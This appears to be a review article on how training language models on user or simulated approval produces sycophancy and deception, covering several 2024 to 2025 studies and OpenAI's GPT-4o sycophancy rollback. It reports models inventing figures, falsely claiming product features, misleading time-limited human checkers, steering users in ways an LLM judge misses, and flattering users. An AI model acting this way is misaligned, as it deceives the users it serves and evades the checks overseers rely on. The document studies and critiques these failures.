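Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging users, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

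The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of it worked in every situation. In one set of conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this behaviour because a question about the weather looks harmless on its own.

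No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful answers. They acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic. The study is good evidence of how training on such feedback affects a model, but it can't be used to estimate how many people would give that feedback.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

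In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They told the models to stay true to the source material. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two messages and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would support or the post they would like. El and Zou did not instruct this simulated audience to reward bad behaviour.

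El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown below, they also trained the models to predict the audience's reasons. The trained models beat the originals in 50.5% (Qwen) and 55.9% (Llama) of sales contests, 53.0% and 54.9% of elections, and 57.5% and 52.4% of contests between posts. GPT-4o checked the messages for five problems, and the table shows the percentage of messages with each one.

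| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Figures in a speech that were not in the source | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Figures in a post that were not in the source | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in a post | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

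Nine of the ten rates rose. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not specify the material.

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell by 29%. The paper's summary also pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in bad behaviour that came from a different model or training method.

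The disinformation measure is also crude. It counts any figure that isn't in the source, so it would flag a harmless calculation and miss a false claim that contains no number. Populist language isn't necessarily deceptive. When El and Zou replaced the personalities with demographic profiles, misleading pitches and populist language still increased. On average, however, invented figures in speeches did not increase, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

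They also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This was close to the simulated customers' 55.9%, although the choices covered only 49 products. A more accurate simulator would therefore still have given the model an incentive to write as it did.

However, deception probably explains very little of the trained model's success. The share of pitches flagged as misleading rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would account for only a small part of the six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too vague for the check to detect. The people in the study also never learned which pitches were misleading, so the study can't show whether they would have minded.

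### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that many ChatGPT users found excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

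OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions had generally looked good, and the small number of real users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically flagged sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after monitoring usage and feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

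The A/B tests used real people, so a poor simulator can't explain the mistake. A simulated user that perfectly reproduced their reactions would also have supported the release. The tests were also badly suited to finding this fault because they measured much the same kind of approval that training had begun to reward. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A compliment may be pleasant at first but become worrying when repeated many times, or when it comes in reply to a plan to stop taking medication.

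It isn't clear how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no figures that would separate their effects, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. The change to the release rules is probably the most useful, since it lets testers block a model that users prefer because it flatters them.

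### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

A false answer with a good argument is harder to spot than flattery, which people can usually recognise once they look for it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval, produces such answers.

The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. A reward model trained on either Arena votes or people's judgments of similar answers scored the answers. The models earned a reward for programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because people who checked programs in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

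The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work accepted before training (%) | Wrong work accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
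| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and made fewer self-contradictory arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote.

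These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The critique doesn't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had also worked on the study of easily influenced users. But the percentages above aren't a reliable estimate of how much ordinary training makes models mislead people. At most, they show that the output of a badly rewarded model can fool people who have only a few minutes to check it.

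### Asking after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, suggest asking for the rating later. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. If s is how things really stand and U(s) is how good the result will be for the person, the two kinds of rating are roughly

immediate value = average of U(s) over what the person now believes

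hindsight value = average of U(s) over what is likely to be true

An assistant can raise the value a person expects from a choice by giving better advice or by making the person more optimistic. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has a 30% chance of having it. Buying it is worth +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. An honest assistant says that it doesn't know whether the television has 8K, so the shopper expects 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 from buying and doesn't buy. A dishonest assistant says that it does have 8K. The shopper is now 95% sure, expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and buys it, although the purchase is still worth −0.4 on average.

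Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In their experiments, a simulated shopper talks to the assistant, decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and then judges the conversation. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but it must not depend on what the assistant said. A program that predicted the outcome from the assistant's false claim might wrongly report that the television has 8K.

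When Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on immediate judgments, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on judgments made in hindsight instead, satisfaction and real value rose together.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two assistants, each trained with one kind of judgment. Real value is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

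| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (%) | 64 | 23 |

This is the clearest evidence from human participants that users' approval can diverge from their interests. A developer who compared the assistants by their immediate ratings would have found them about equal, although using one of them was on average worse than buying nothing. Simulated shoppers provided the judgments for training, but the 3.74 rating came from people, so even a perfect simulation of people's immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

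Training with hindsight on shopping alone also slightly reduced sycophancy on TrustLLM, a general test where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate judgments 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. These differences are too small to be strong evidence.

Hindsight is easy to use in a shop, because the requirement is clear and the result is known at once. For advice about a career or a marriage, the outcome may take years, and a simulation of it could easily be wrong. Hindsight can also miss good decisions that the assistant prevented. In the study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have lowered their rating of an assistant that talked them out of a suitable television, as the booking assistant talked people out of trips.

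### Penalising false beliefs

A developer can also measure deception separately and penalise it, however satisfied the user is. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of messages

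Suppose a house has a large garden but no garage, and a buyer starts out 50% sure of each feature. Her beliefs are off by 0.5 on each, or 1.0 in total. The seller says that parking has never been a problem, and she becomes 90% sure that there is a garage. Her beliefs are now off by 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, which is 0.4 more than before. If the seller sent four messages, the score is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. The seller may have said nothing false, so a check for false statements could miss that the buyer was misled.

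Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate 60 conversations for deception. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with those ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures, such as counting false statements.

They also compared Llama base models with the assistants built from them. The 70-billion-parameter assistant was more deceptive than its base model when it played a seller who wanted a buyer to visit a house (0.67 against 0.20, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1), but less deceptive when it played a nutritionist (0.33 against 0.52). Ordinary assistant training therefore doesn't always make a model more deceptive. The effect may depend on whether misleading the listener helps with the task.

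The researchers then used several methods to train an 8-billion-weight base model to play the seller. Task reward measures how well the seller did its job.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 8B assistant | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 70B assistant, instructed to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for both honesty and task reward | 0.41 | 0.29 |
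| Reinforcement learning against deception, best method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best method reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the standard assistant, but task reward fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, but a company might if its sales fell that much. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations halved deception with almost no loss of task reward, which could make it the better choice in practice. Instructing the larger assistant to be truthful didn't work, and El and Zou's instructions to stay true to the source hadn't prevented misleading pitches either.

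The training covered only the house-selling task, and the listener was a language model that tended to believe whatever it heard. The researchers used the same measure of deception for training and testing, so the seller could have learned to exploit errors in the model that estimated the listener's beliefs. They don't report people's ratings of the trained seller.

The measure also requires a list of true facts. A developer has one for a house or a failed booking, but not for a question such as whether to leave a job. An assistant can also harm someone without giving them a false belief. A person who tells a chatbot that they want to start drinking again may know exactly what will happen, and the chatbot can still encourage them. A penalty for false beliefs would not apply to that answer. A rating in hindsight might penalize it, if the simulation continued long enough after the first drink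 to include the harm.
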